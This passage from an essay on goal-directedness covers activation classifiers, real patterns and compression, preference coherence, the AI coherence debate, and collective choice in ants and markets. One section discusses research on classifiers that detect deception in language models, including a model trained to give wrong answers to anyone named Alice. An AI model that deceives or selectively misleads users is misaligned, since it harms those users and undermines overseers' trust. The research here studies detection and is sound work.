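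Language models have no short list of states, so Xu and Rivera used the sparsity of training feedback as a stand-in for goal-directedness. They trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B, Meta's 2023 model, further on math problems. Some copies got feedback on every token ("dense" training) and others on only one or ten tokens picked at random ("sparse" training). They expected sparse feedback to encourage goal-directedness because infrequent rewards favor agents that plan ahead. A classifier trained on the copies' activations recognized dense training with more than 70% accuracy. On copies trained on a different set of math problems, it put the one-token, ten-token and dense versions in the right order. It also classified a model as sparse, with about 66% accuracy, when that model had been trained by a common method that uses comparisons between pairs of answers.

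However, this classifier detects how a model was trained, not whether it has goals. The experiment was supposed to help find out whether sparse training gives a model goals, and Xu and Rivera acknowledged that they had no independent way to check. In a simpler setting, they took policies for a game in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger, and changed 70 to 80 of the actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. Their classifiers rated the spoiled policies about as goal-directed as the originals. They suspected that the classifiers were mostly measuring how often the taxi stayed put, though they also wondered whether the definition of coherence behind the test was right.

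The same lack of a check has hindered later work on detecting deception. Researchers have trained many classifiers on activations to recognize when a language model is lying or deceiving, but Smith and colleagues argue that nobody yet has the clearly labeled examples needed to evaluate one. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is obviously skeptical, the second, simpler explanation looks better. Similarly, a language model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be trying to deceive her, but they think it is probably just responding to the name.

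Looking inside a system doesn't yet replace the intentional stance. A classifier needs examples of systems that have a goal and systems that don't, and researchers currently sort them largely by what each system does when circumstances change. Smith and colleagues add that a classifier will work on new cases only if something similar happens inside the system each time. Nothing similar happens inside Block's machine from one lie to the next, so no classifier could find its lies.

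### A neural network made of goats

Adrian de Wynter, a researcher at Microsoft, thinks his colleagues attribute human traits to language models far too easily. According to IBM (2026), he reviewed hundreds of computer science papers over two years and found that 57% assumed such traits from the start. Of the papers that set out to study these traits, 77% concluded that they exist.

*If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II* (De Wynter, 2026) describes a neural network built inside a strategy game from 1999. According to IBM, De Wynter used the game's map editor to make logic gates, the basic switches of a computer, with goats as the signals. A goat on grass is a 0 and a goat on a bridge is a 1. When a gate operates, the game removes the old goats and puts a new one at the output. He then described the goats in the language of AI research, as agents that cooperate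 and pass on information. In his abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism*, he says that he isn't arguing for or against human-like attributes in language models, only that conclusions about them could be wrong. He adds that Lego or the Greater Boston area could replace the game.

De Wynter is right that this vocabulary is easy to apply. But the goats are not a reason to deny that a large network has goals, because an odd material proves very little. The intentional stance works on the chess player in the Game of Life even though that player is made of flickering squares. No single goat wants anything, but neither does a single transistor or, presumably, a single neuron. Calling de Wynter's small network an agent is a mistake because, as with the lectern, the description doesn't help anyone predict what it will do. The description would help a great deal if someone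 ran a full chess program on goats.

His language model rebuilt out of goats would keep the same behavior and procedure and change only the material. That should trouble people who think that goals need silicon or living cells, but neither Dennett nor Fodor thought so. Block's example, by contrast, kept the behavior but replaced the procedure, which is a real difficulty for anyone who judges goals by behavior alone. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that it is a mistake to treat a language model as a unified subject with stable goals, and also a mistake to dismiss it as a mere manipulator of symbols, because current models show substantial understanding within limited domains.

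## Does compression separate real patterns from invented ones?

Calling de Wynter's small network of goats an agent was a mistake because the description saved nobody any work. This reason holds only if there is a fact about how much work a description saves. Dennett also assumed there is such a fact when he called a pattern real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map. But a description's length depends on the language it is written in. If a suitable language can make any data look patterned, Dennett's test can't separate real patterns from invented ones.

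### Naming a frame in one bit

To stop a sender from giving chosen frames short names, Dennett required a code to be "entirely general", with a name for every possible frame. Petersen (2018), in *Composition as pattern*, described a code that meets this requirement but still gives a chosen frame a short name. He stores the frame inside a universal Turing machine. If a program begins with 1, the modified machine prints the stored frame. If it begins with 0, the machine drops the 0 and runs the rest as the original machine would. If the sender stores frame F, which is pure static, sending it takes one bit instead of 900, and every other frame takes only one bit more than before. Petersen remarked that Dennett either didn't notice this problem or chose not to address it.

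Every finite set of data is compressible in some universal language, but no single language can compress many frames by much. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible 900-bit frames and fewer than 2⁸⁹¹ descriptions of 890 bits or less, so any language shortens fewer than one frame in 512 by ten bits or more.

Gładziejewski (2025) explains in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* that code lengths are closely related to probabilities. In an efficient code, something with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits, so a one-bit name corresponds to a probability of a half. Using Petersen's machine is therefore like assuming, before any data arrive, that there is an even chance of receiving exactly frame F, which nobody would assume without having already seen the frame.

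### A constant that can swamp the data

Switching from one standard universal language to another changes the length of the shortest description by at most a constant, because a program in one language can interpret programs in the other. Suppose an interpreter for language V takes 2,000 bits in language U. Putting it in front of a 300-bit program in V gives a 2,300-bit program in U. The same interpreter works for every program in V, so the shortest description of any data is at most 2,000 bits longer in U than in V.

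The constant matters a great deal when there is little data. An ordinary machine can simulate Petersen's only if its interpreter contains frame F, which takes about 900 bits. A guarantee that two description lengths differ by at most about 900 bits is useless for a single frame of 900 dots. But a thousand frames of static take about 900,000 bits, and Petersen's trick could shorten that by only about 0.1 percent.

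Gładziejewski gives an example with even fewer data, the 16-digit string 0110111001101110. He scores each description by adding the bits needed to state its rule to the number of digits the rule gets wrong, leaving out the bits needed to say "repeat". Of the three descriptions he compares, he prefers "01101111 twice". But the string is exactly "01101110 twice", which he doesn't list. The way errors are counted also matters, because an efficient code needs about seven bits to identify which two of 16 digits are wrong and about 13 to identify which ten are.

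| Description | Bits for the rule | Wrong digits | Total at one bit per error | Total if the code locates the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 eight times | 2 | 10 | 12 | about 15 |
| 01101111 twice | 8 | 2 | 10 | about 15 |
| 01101110 twice | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| The string itself | 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

The first two rules are now equally good. The receiver also needs to know how many errors to expect, which takes about four more bits and makes both descriptions longer than the string itself. The exact rule still takes only 12 bits. With 16 digits, the choice of code can decide whether a poor rule passes Dennett's test, but a good rule passes either way.

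Petersen suggests using a very small universal machine, as the standard textbook recommends, because a small machine has little room for built-in shortcuts to particular patterns. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, accept this remedy and say we can think of the reference machine as an ordinary programming language such as Python. But a typical Python interpreter takes millions of bits, so the constant is too large to give a useful limit for one frame. We trust Python here mainly because its designers had never seen the frame and so couldn't have tailored the language to it.

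Petersen also compares the choice of machine to the choice of reference frame for measuring velocity. People usually give speeds relative to the Earth without saying so, and they can similarly leave it unstated that the machine is a human brain. He expects any creature that has evolved in a harsh environment to be fairly good at compressing the things that matter to it.

### New cases and cheaper rivals

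One safeguard against rigged codes is to choose the code first and then test whether the pattern holds in unseen data. The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross made this a requirement in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). They thought Dennett counted too many patterns as real and let their reality depend on how much noise an observer would tolerate.

Their definition, which McAllister (2026) quotes in full in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, has two conditions. First, the pattern must be projectible, which means that someone can use it to predict cases beyond those in which they found it. Second, it must have a model that encodes some data with less logical depth than the bit map does, and no physically possible device could predict the same data by using another real pattern with even less logical depth. Logical depth is roughly how long a computer takes to produce the data from a very short description.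 It is an awkward measure to use here, because a computer can print a bit map almost immediately. McAllister treats the condition as a requirement for economy of description.

According to Champagne, Ross proposed an earlier version in 2000. It required the pattern to reveal something that nobody could track without it, but didn't mention more efficient rivals.

Someone looking at bar code might notice that dots twenty places apart in a row have the same color. This pattern predicts new rows well, but she has to list the first twenty dots of each row before she can predict the rest. The rule "ten black, ten white" takes fewer bits to state and predicts the same matches, so her pattern doesn't count as real under the definition.

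McAllister objects that the reference to physically possible devices relies on current physics to decide what the world contains, which is the point in question. He also says that the second condition leaves at most one real pattern in any set of data, for no good reason. This second objection seems too quick. The sea surface is about 20 kilometers higher at the equator than at the poles, and about 150 meters higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka. The first pattern has a shorter description, but nobody could use it to predict the second, so both should count as real.

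Suñé and Martínez agree that a theory should exclude redundant patterns, meaning those we could ignore without losing any information about the data, but they constructed a case in which Ladyman and Ross's definition fails to do so. Their own definition uses *conditional* Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data given some other information. For example, a program that reproduces a recorded conversation can be shorter if it can use a library of statistics about speech. We can use this measure to detect redundancy. If we already have "ten black, ten white", being told that dots twenty places apart match doesn't shorten the description any further.

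They also argue that finding the shortest description of everything isn't the same as finding patterns. The best description separates all the regularity in the data from all the noise, but scientists usually study partial patterns. Geneticists, for example, study CpG islands, stretches of DNA where the letter C is followed by G unusually often, although knowing where these are isn't enough to reconstruct the genome.

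### How much the interpreter adds

Tyler Millhouse's *Really Real Patterns* focuses on the work an interpreter has to do. He agrees with Dennett that patterns come in degrees. In an example reproduced in Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?*, the compressed size of a checkerboard image rises from 1 KB to the full 65 KB as the noise increases.

But scientists also claim that physical systems have certain patterns, for instance that a device is running a certain program. They then need a rule for which physical states count as which states of the program. Millhouse thinks the pattern is more real when a shorter computer program can apply this rule faithfully. The rule is simple when the physical states that count as the same resemble one another and differ from the rest. For example, all the positions of a light switch near the top count as "on" and all those near the bottom as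 "off".

Secret codes show how an interpretation can invent a pattern. Suppose a spy disguises a 100-letter message by shifting each letter along the alphabet by its own random number. Anyone who intercepts it can choose shifts that turn it into any 100-letter message they like. The key they choose is as long as the message, and all the meaning of their reading comes from it.

Yet the spy's colleague needs an equally long key, and the message she finds is really there. She had the key before the text arrived, and a wrong key would almost certainly have produced gibberish. So an elaborate interpretation isn't always invented, though we should be suspicious if someone produced it after seeing the data. A Santa Fe Institute summary gives a cautious version of Millhouse's claim, that the more complex the interpretation, the less real the pattern is *likely* to be.

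The summary gives the example of a dead salmon whose brain scan seemed to show activity. A scan covers many thousands of regions, and if researchers test each one separately, some will look active by chance. Different regions would probably look active in a second scan, so new data would have exposed this mistake too.

Millhouse measures interpretations by the length of a program, so his test also depends on the choice of programming language. The additive constant between languages again matters for small systems.

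### If any pattern is real, all are

McAllister argues that no test can separate real patterns from bogus ones. His chapter is in a 2026 volume that Millhouse, Petersen and Ross edited on Dennett's paper. Any series of measurements is the sum of any pattern you like and a remainder, much as 7 is 4 + 3, 5 + 2 or 100 − 93. So there are infinitely many ways to split data into pattern and noise, and scientists use several at once, as oceanographers do with sea height.

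He sets two rules for deciding which of these patterns correspond to something in the world. We can't assume in advance what the world contains, and the answer can't depend on anyone's preferences. Requiring noise to be below 10%, for instance, would break the second rule, because 10% is just someone's choice.

McAllister argues that projectibility fails his second rule. Suppose two patterns fit the old data with the same amount of noise, and only one fits the new data as well as it fit the old. The other is still present in the new data, with more noise. We have learned how noisy it is, but he sees no reason to conclude that it is less real.

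He rejects economy of description too. He imagines an experiment whose data contain two patterns, one produced by a real cause and one with no cause. By changing the other influences on the experiment, someone could hide the first pattern with noise, so that the second compresses the data better than the first.

His positive argument is that the world causes the whole of every measurement, so something in the world must cause each part of it. One scientist may use as evidence what another discards as noise. Astronomers studying starlight ignored the traces of ozone in the Earth's atmosphere, but Elizabeth Griffin later used their old records to study how ozone levels changed during the twentieth century. McAllister (2011) concluded in *What do patterns in empirical data tell us* that the world must contain all possible structures. In the 2026 chapter he calls this a further hunch.

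### Betting on the next frame

A betting example shows what is wrong with this argument. Suppose Jones bets that each dot will follow plain bar code, while a rival bets that each dot will match frame E. On frame E, the rival makes no mistakes and Jones gets a third of the dots wrong. On a new frame with the same amount of noise, placed independently, Jones still gets a third wrong. The rival is right only where the noise changed a dot in both frames or in neither, which happens with probability ⅔ × ⅔ + ⅓ × ⅓, or about 56%. That is slightly better than chance, and only because frame E contains bar code.

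McAllister could reply that the rival's pattern is still there, with 44% noise, and that any cutoff would be arbitrary. But for black and white dots, 50% noise is not an arbitrary cutoff, because at that level, as in frame F, knowing the pattern doesn't help anyone predict a dot. Almost any pattern picked at random would be about this noisy, so saying that frame F contains a portrait of Napoleon with 50% noise tells us nothing about the frame.

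McAllister also imagines a complete set of all the observations ever made in science. It contains every pattern with some amount of noise, and he argues that the order in which people made the observations can't matter. He is right about the order, but we can still score bets on the observations. In an efficient code, the length of a description is the sum of −log₂ of the probabilities the code gives to each item in turn. If those probabilities come from a single assignment to the whole set, the total is the same in any order. A short description is therefore equivalent to a successful series of bets, even when there is nothing left to predict.

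His example of the buried cause is a good reason not to infer causes from compression alone. But if someone has arranged the experiment so that the second pattern reliably appears, that arrangement is a cause of the pattern. The example is also not much of a problem for Dennett, because he already denied that frame F contains bar code even though a bar-code program produced it.

The positive argument is weaker. Something can cause the whole without each part having a cause of its own. If a sandwich costs seven dollars, we can split the price into four and three, but the baker need not have had a reason for charging the four.

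In earlier work, McAllister claimed that scientific data can't be compressed at all. Suñé and Martínez reply that this is hard to reconcile with file formats such as FLAC and TIFF, which can compress recordings and images without losing any data.

### Patterns in more than one kind of data

Betting rules out the patterns that do no better than chance, but many others remain. Like Dennett, Gładziejewski thinks the choice among these depends on our goals and limits, but he adds that the brain learns by compressing sensory input.

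He therefore holds that if a brain in a vat receives exactly the same signals as you do, the door in its virtual world is as real as yours, because the signals contain the same patterns. Anyone who finds this unacceptable will want real patterns to meet some further condition besides compressing a single stream of data.

Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, asks for more than compression. He thinks Dennett's Game of Life example is misleading because a glider can be detected only by looking at the cells, whereas the things scientists study can be detected in several independent ways. Physicists and chemists all came to accept atoms only after very different methods had given matching figures for the number of atoms in a given amount of matter. Similarly, scientists worked out that cosmic rays are charged particles, not light, from the effect of the Earth's magnetic field on their intensity.

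This is a demanding test, and an invented pattern would be very unlikely to pass it. The test wouldn't help the brain in the vat, since all its instrument readings would reach it through the same signals. Ladyman also doesn't think any single level of description is fundamental. For example, an iron bar is continuous in one successful theory and a lattice of atoms in another. Wallace (2024), who discusses the same problem in physics, thinks real patterns are only part of the answer. He also relies on the view that a theory's mathematical structure matters more than the objects it mentions.

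## Can the same choices be coherent under one description and incoherent under another?

Like Ladyman's iron bar, a chooser can look quite different at different levels of description. It can be coherent under one description and incoherent under another, even if the only thing that changes is how finely we tell its options apart. (Whether a whole can be coherent when its parts are not is a different question, because there the chooser changes too.)

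### A cycle among apples

Suppose Ann always takes an apple over a pear, whatever the variety. Among apples, she takes a Gala over a Fuji, a Fuji over a Braeburn and a Braeburn over a Gala. If her options are described only as "apple" and "pear", utilities of 1 and 0 fit all her choices. If the descriptions include the variety, no utility function fits, because her choices among apples run in a cycle.

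A grocer who only wants to know how many apples and pears to order can ignore the cycle, but it starts to matter when swapping costs something. Suppose Ann has a Gala, and a trader charges her one coin per swap. She pays for a Braeburn, then for a Fuji, then for a Gala like the one she started with. If we count only fruit, she is back where she began, but if we also count coins, she has lost three.

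A single payment wouldn't show that Ann's choices were incoherent. Someone who likes Braeburns best might sensibly pay a coin for one, and would look wasteful only under a description that left out the variety. But with three varieties and a consistent ranking, nobody would pay to trade up more than twice, whereas Ann will pay as often as the trader asks.

Eventually Ann's choices no longer fit the coarse ranking either. Suppose she values having an apple instead of a pear at ten coins. After eleven swaps at one coin each, she has an apple and 89 coins, which she values less than a pear and 100 coins. She would have done better to take a pear at the start and refuse to trade. If the swaps were free, she could keep swapping indefinitely and lose nothing that the coarse description includes.

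### A consistent ranking with no answer

The opposite can also happen. Suppose Bob ranks his ways of getting to work, from best to worst, as sitting on the train, sitting on the bus, standing on the bus and standing on the train. Utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1 fit this ranking, so his preferences are coherent. But the ranking doesn't determine whether he prefers the train to the bus, because sitting on the train is his best option and standing on it is his worst.

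The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey's formula gives an answer if we know the odds. The value of a coarse option is the average value of its versions, weighted by how likely each version is if the chooser takes that option (Mamou 2018, *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*). If Bob has an even chance of a seat on either, the train and the bus are both worth 2.5. If his chance of a seat on the train rises to 60%, the train is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8, and he should take it. If it falls to 40%, the train is worth 2.2, and he should take the bus. Someone who recorded only "train" and "bus" would think Bob kept changing his mind.

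A fine ranking gives a coarse one whatever the odds if, for any two coarse options, every version of one ranks above every version of the other. Ties aside, this means that each coarse option occupies an unbroken stretch of the fine ranking. Bob's ranking fails this condition because both bus options come between the two train options. If a fine ranking meets the condition and is consistent, the coarse ranking is consistent too, because if every version of A ranks above every version of B, and every version of B above every version of C, then every version of A ranks above every version of C.

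Every apple beats every pear, so Ann's choices satisfy the condition even though she has no consistent fine ranking. When the condition holds and the coarse ranking is consistent, any cycle must lie within one coarse option, because a chain of choices that moved from apples to pears could never return to apples.

### Maurice stays at home

Choices that look incoherent can become coherent if we describe the options more finely. The philosopher John Broome gave the example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Filipović (2024) recounts Maurice's reasons in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. Cities bore him and mountains frighten him, but he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering, while choosing Rome over the mountains merely seems cultured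 to him.

Maurice can therefore say that "home" is two options. Staying at home without being a coward is worth 4 to him, Rome 3, mountaineering 2, and staying at home as a coward 1. These numbers fit all three of his choices.

Suppose a trader charges Maurice a coin for each change of plan. Maurice is due to stay at home, but when he hears about a mountaineering trip he pays to go on it. He then pays to go to Rome instead, and finally to stay at home. If staying at home is the same option at the end as at the start, he has wasted three coins. Maurice could say that he paid to stay at home without being a coward, although he did turn down the mountaineering trip along the way. Filipović points out that money-pump arguments don't help here unless we assume that exchangeable commodities are the right level of description.

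Broome saw that this defence could excuse any cycle of choices. If someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, we can split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C", rank the first at the top and the second at the bottom, and the cycle disappears. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, who cares only about returns but chooses Fiat shares over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen, and Volkswagen over Fiat, because of his feelings about each pair. If Herb can split "Fiat" in this way, the ban on cycles rules out no pattern of choices.

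### Any behavior maximizes something

Writers on AI have had a similar debate about machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued that incoherent choices do worse than alternatives that are easy to find, so strong optimization should remove any incoherence that humans could spot. A very capable AI would then look to us as if it were maximizing expected utility. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarizes the objection of Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, that maximizing some utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed, because all behavior maximizes some utility function but not all behavior is goal-directed.

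The first premise is easy to verify. A utility function can assign 1 to the system's actual history and 0 to every other history. Even a robot whose motors follow a random number generator maximizes such a function.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, largely sided with Shah in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He pointed out that the standard theory concerns what an agent would choose among mutually exclusive outcomes at a single moment. But Yudkowsky's argument is about behavior observed over time, so it needs a new definition of coherence.

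Ngo considered defining outcomes either as snapshots of the world at an instant or as entire histories of the world. Suppose a traveler pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are snapshots, she has paid $150 to end up where she started. If they are histories, she may like going round in a circle, and no theorem requires an agent to care about snapshots instead.

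Restricting agents to goals about snapshots would also exclude sensible goals. Ngo gave the example of an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. No snapshot shows whether she has succeeded, because records can be lost or forged. Snapshots also don't repeat, since the traveler comes back slightly older and with new memories. Someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts it a second later seems inconsistent, but the second time he remembers having refused.

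Ngo concluded that the claim about coherent AI could be substantial only if we sort outcomes by the features that humans consider important, and that the standard arguments no longer apply once we do. He preferred to talk about "goal-directedness", which is openly subjective. He later added that he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, though he still stood by his overall argument.

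The *Comment* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued that incoherence tends to get corrected: an agent may notice that it is wasting resources and reform itself, its makers or a selection process may eliminate wasteful designs, or competitors may beat it. *Agency and Coherence* imagines a population of replicators with random reflexes, some of which turn one situation into a second, then a third, then back into the first. A replicator that spends energy on this cycle has less left for copying itself.

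These replies explain why some descriptions of the options matter more than others, but they don't refute Shah, because they depend on facts about the world that no coherence theorem contains. The trader takes Ann's coins however she describes her apples, and going round in circles uses up a replicator's energy whether or not it likes doing so. Selection therefore favors coherence about whatever affects which agents are selected, but it doesn't remove cycles that waste nothing. And if a machine's training rewards the way it does something as well as the result, the machine may well end up caring about histories.

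### Who decides which differences count?

Economists have often treated preferences as being only about bundles of goods. The economist Amartya Sen imagined a guest who chooses one of two desserts and leaves the other for the host. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but out of politeness takes a small apple over a big one. If only the fruit counts, these preferences form a cycle. Schwarz objects that real people also care about things like what is left for others, so economists' utility functions often misrepresent what people value.

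Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only when the difference gives someone a rational ground for preferring one to the other. If staying at home really would be cowardly, Maurice can split it into two options. This rule needs a theory of what it is rational to care about, which has to come from outside decision theory. Filipović shows how hard that theory would be to write. Suppose Maurice would spend the day at home watching a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having refused to climb one. It is hard to say whether that is a good enough reason to split the option.

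The philosopher James Dreier wanted to let the chooser decide. He would ask Maurice to imagine staying at home with no question of cowardice, and to compare that with mountaineering. If Maurice still preferred mountaineering, his preferences would be inconsistent after all.

Mamou thinks Dreier's test can fail people whose choices make sense. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing and loves Rome even more, but being in Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She may never prefer home to skiing, so she would fail the test. Filipović objects that the test is too easy to pass, because Herb could say that he likes Fiat-offered-with-Renault more than Volkswagen.

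Mamou thinks decision theory doesn't have to answer the question. It assumes that the description already includes everything the chooser cares about, and checks only whether the preferences are consistent. A separate theory, which nobody has yet written, should determine which descriptions are acceptable. Filipović replies that Herb does care which shares are on offer together, so a theory that respected his interests would have to accept his description. Filipović suggests giving up fine splitting and accepting that the ban on cycles applies only in some domains. We might then apply the ban to Herb's investments but not to Maurice's holidays, but somebody would have to justify which domains it covers.

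### What the lectern rules out

The philosophers were asking which preferences are rational. If we only want to know whether a system has goals, we can use a test that doesn't depend on what is worth caring about. An attributed goal should improve on the predictions we could make without it. Attributing a "wish" to stay put to Dennett's lectern fails this test, because "it doesn't move" is just as short and predicts the same thing.

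The utility function that fits the random robot is about as long as a list of the robot's turns, and it doesn't help predict the next one. If the robot turns left or right at random 1,000 times, the list takes 1,000 bits, and a utility function that rewards exactly that sequence takes about as many.

Herb fails too, because his ranking takes more bits to specify than the choices it is supposed to explain. His three choices take three bits to list, one for each pair of shares. Splitting Fiat in two gives four options, which can be ranked in 24 orders, so specifying his ranking takes almost five bits.

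Describing Maurice as afraid of looking like a coward does no better if we know only those three choices. But that description also predicts other things, for example that he will accept a dare or jump off the high diving board when his friends are watching. Over many such choices, it could easily save more bits than it takes to state. "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" predicts only what Herb will do when offered that pair again.

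A goal can be silly and still pass the test. Filipović also imagines Herb marking down Italian car shares relative to German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War. That is a terrible way to pick shares, but if he does it consistently, knowing about it would help us predict what he will do with other Italian and German companies.

The test also doesn't require goals to be about the state of the world at a single moment. "She likes going round in a circle" is short and correctly predicts the traveler's next trip. But "She always drives to the next city" is also short and makes the same prediction, so her trips so far don't show that she has a goal. If the road to San Jose were closed and she found another way there, we would have reason to attribute the goal to her.

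Describing options too finely can also hide patterns. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he ordered 500 shares of General Motors. If they didn't realize that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market, they would be missing a real pattern.

Prediction can thus rule out many descriptions of a system's options, but someone still has to choose what to predict. The grocer wants to know whether Ann will buy apples or pears, while the trader wants to know which apple she will pay for next. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure of how well a goal predicts behavior, also requires its user to pick the variables that the goal concerns first.

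## Can a whole be coherent when its parts are not?

Ann was one chooser described in two ways, but an ant colony is a different chooser from its ants, and a committee is a different chooser from its members. A colony can have consistent preferences even though its ants are inconsistent when biologists test them alone. A committee can also contradict itself even though every member is consistent.

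### Ants and decoys

Adding an inferior option to a menu shouldn't change which of the other options someone picks. If the choices come from one utility function, the new option gets a low number and the other numbers stay as they were. Real choosers often break this rule. According to Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*, honeybees and hummingbirds with two equally tempting sources of nectar can start to prefer one when a third, worse source is added. Biologists call the inferior option a decoy.

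Edwards and Pratt (2009), in *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies*, tested whether decoys influence the choices of colonies of the acorn ant *Temnothorax curvispinosus*. A colony has 50 to 200 ants and can live inside a single nutshell. When something destroys their nest, scouts look for a new one, and if enough of them gather at the same site, they start carrying their nestmates there. Edwards and Pratt offered 26 colonies two artificial nests. Nest A was dark inside, which the ants like, but had a wide entrance that would be hard to defend. Nest B had a narrow entrance but was bright. About half the colonies chose each nest.

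Edwards and Pratt then added one of two decoys. The first was as dark as A but had a wider entrance, so it was plainly worse than A but not than B, which was brighter. The second had the same narrow entrance as B but was brighter inside. An online discussion, *Contradictory in studies about ants*, reproduces the measurements: 40 lux and a 9.5 mm entrance for the first decoy, 300 lux and 1.6 mm for the second. If the colonies had behaved like the bees, the first decoy would have pushed them toward A and the second toward B. Neither had any noticeable effect. The experiment could have missed a small effect, though, because with 26 colonies the share choosing A typically varies by about ten percentage points by chance.

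Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, found that a decoy option changed the preferences of lone ants but not those of colonies.

Pratt thinks the colonies do better because each ant knows less. A scout in a colony typically visits only one nest, so she can't make the comparison that misleads a lone ant. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, found signs of this in how long the ants took to decide. Lone workers of a related species took longer with two nests than with one, as expected if they were comparing them, whereas colonies decided faster with two. Neither result was conclusive, since a difference that large would turn up about one time in 25 if there were no real effect.

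If the nests are in a race, and a colony moves into whichever is ready first, we should expect it to settle faster when it has two nests to choose from than when it has only one. Suppose a colony is equally likely to take 60 or 100 minutes to settle in a given nest, or 80 on average. With two such nests, it will need 100 minutes only when both are slow, so the average falls to 70. A decoy has little influence on this race because it is rarely ready first and doesn't speed up either of the other nests.

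A colony's workers mostly avoid the comparison that leads a lone ant to choose irrationally, so it would be misleading to say that the colony combines irrational preferences into rational ones. Sasaki and colleagues also point out that workers rarely make decisions away from their colony, and that evolution hasn't shaped them to do so.

A colony can even rank options more finely than any of its members can. Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017), in *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, studied a different ant and proposed that each worker only accepts or rejects an option, but that some workers have higher thresholds than others. Suppose ten workers have thresholds from 1 to 10, and each accepts any nest that reaches her threshold. Seven workers accept a nest of quality 7, and four accept a nest of quality 4. Only three of the ten respond differently to the two nests,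 yet the colony reliably prefers the better one.

Colonies also make mistakes that lone ants don't. In *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013) found that colonies did better than lone ants at hard choices but worse at easy ones. On the easiest task, according to National Geographic's *Madness of crowds*, lone ants were right about 90% of the time and colonies about 80%. This is probably because a poor nest can, by luck, attract enough scouts for the colony to choose it.

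Ants that recruit other ants create positive feedback, so a small early lead for one option can grow. Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011), in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, showed that the best strength for this feedback depends on the number of options. A group's preference can therefore change when the number of options changes. The colonies in the decoy experiments avoided this kind of inconsistency, so whether a colony looks coherent depends partly on the experiment.

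### Buyers who spend at random

Unlike ants, which have some sense of a good nest, the buyers that the economist Gary Becker considered in 1962 have no preferences at all. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* (Moscati and Tubaro, 2011) describes his model, in which consumers pick with equal probability from all the combinations of goods that would use up their money.

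Suppose 10,000 people each have $100 to spend on coffee and tea, which both cost a dollar a packet. Each person spends a random amount on coffee and the rest on tea. On average they spend $50 on coffee, which buys 50 packets. If the price of coffee doubles, they will still spend $50 on average, but this will buy only 25 packets. The crowd buys less of a good when its price rises, as economics textbooks predict, although nobody in it is trying to save money.

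The individual buyers are much less sensible. A quarter of them will spend more than twice as much on coffee after its price doubles, and so buy more of it. Indifference between all the combinations can't explain their choices. A buyer who is indifferent when both goods cost a dollar must value a packet of coffee as much as a packet of tea, so she should buy only tea once coffee costs two dollars. The only utility function that fits their choices gives every combination the same number.

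Yet Peck (2006) shows that the crowd's average purchases match those of one perfectly coherent buyer, who maximizes what economists call a Cobb-Douglas utility function. Here that means making the number of coffee packets times the number of tea packets as large as possible. With coffee at two dollars, 25 packets of coffee and 50 of tea give 1,250, while 20 and 60, or 30 and 40, give 1,200. Peck adds that the spending needn't be evenly spread. If people spent 30% of their money on coffee on average, the crowd would look like one coherent buyer who always spent 30%.

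The budget causes most of this effect. When the price doubles, the most coffee anyone can buy falls from 100 packets to 50, and random purchases shrink with that limit. Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, recalls that the economist Israel Kirzner objected. Kirzner argued that Becker hadn't eliminated rationality, because Becker assumed that buyers accept the prices they face. Somebody has to arrive at those prices, and Becker's model doesn't explain how.

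In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced the people in an experimental market with computer programs that made random bids and offers. They measured efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders obtained. When the programs could not buy for more than a unit was worth to them or sell for less than it cost them, efficiency rose to nearly 100%.

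A small market shows why such a simple rule helps so much. Suppose three buyers value a unit at 10, 8 and 4, and three sellers have costs of 3, 5 and 9. The traders can gain at most 10 in total, which they do if the first two buyers buy from the first two sellers. Without the rule, the buyer who values the unit at 4 might buy from the seller whose cost is 9, which would reduce the total gain by 5. With the rule, that buyer can trade only with the seller whose cost is 3, and only if that seller asks for 4 or less before a buyer with a higher limit takes the unit. Even if the traders meet in the unluckiest order and keep going until no more trades are allowed, they still gain 5.

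### Three sensible voters

Alice, Ben and Cara are on a committee that will build a park, a library or a pool. Each has a consistent ranking of the three options.

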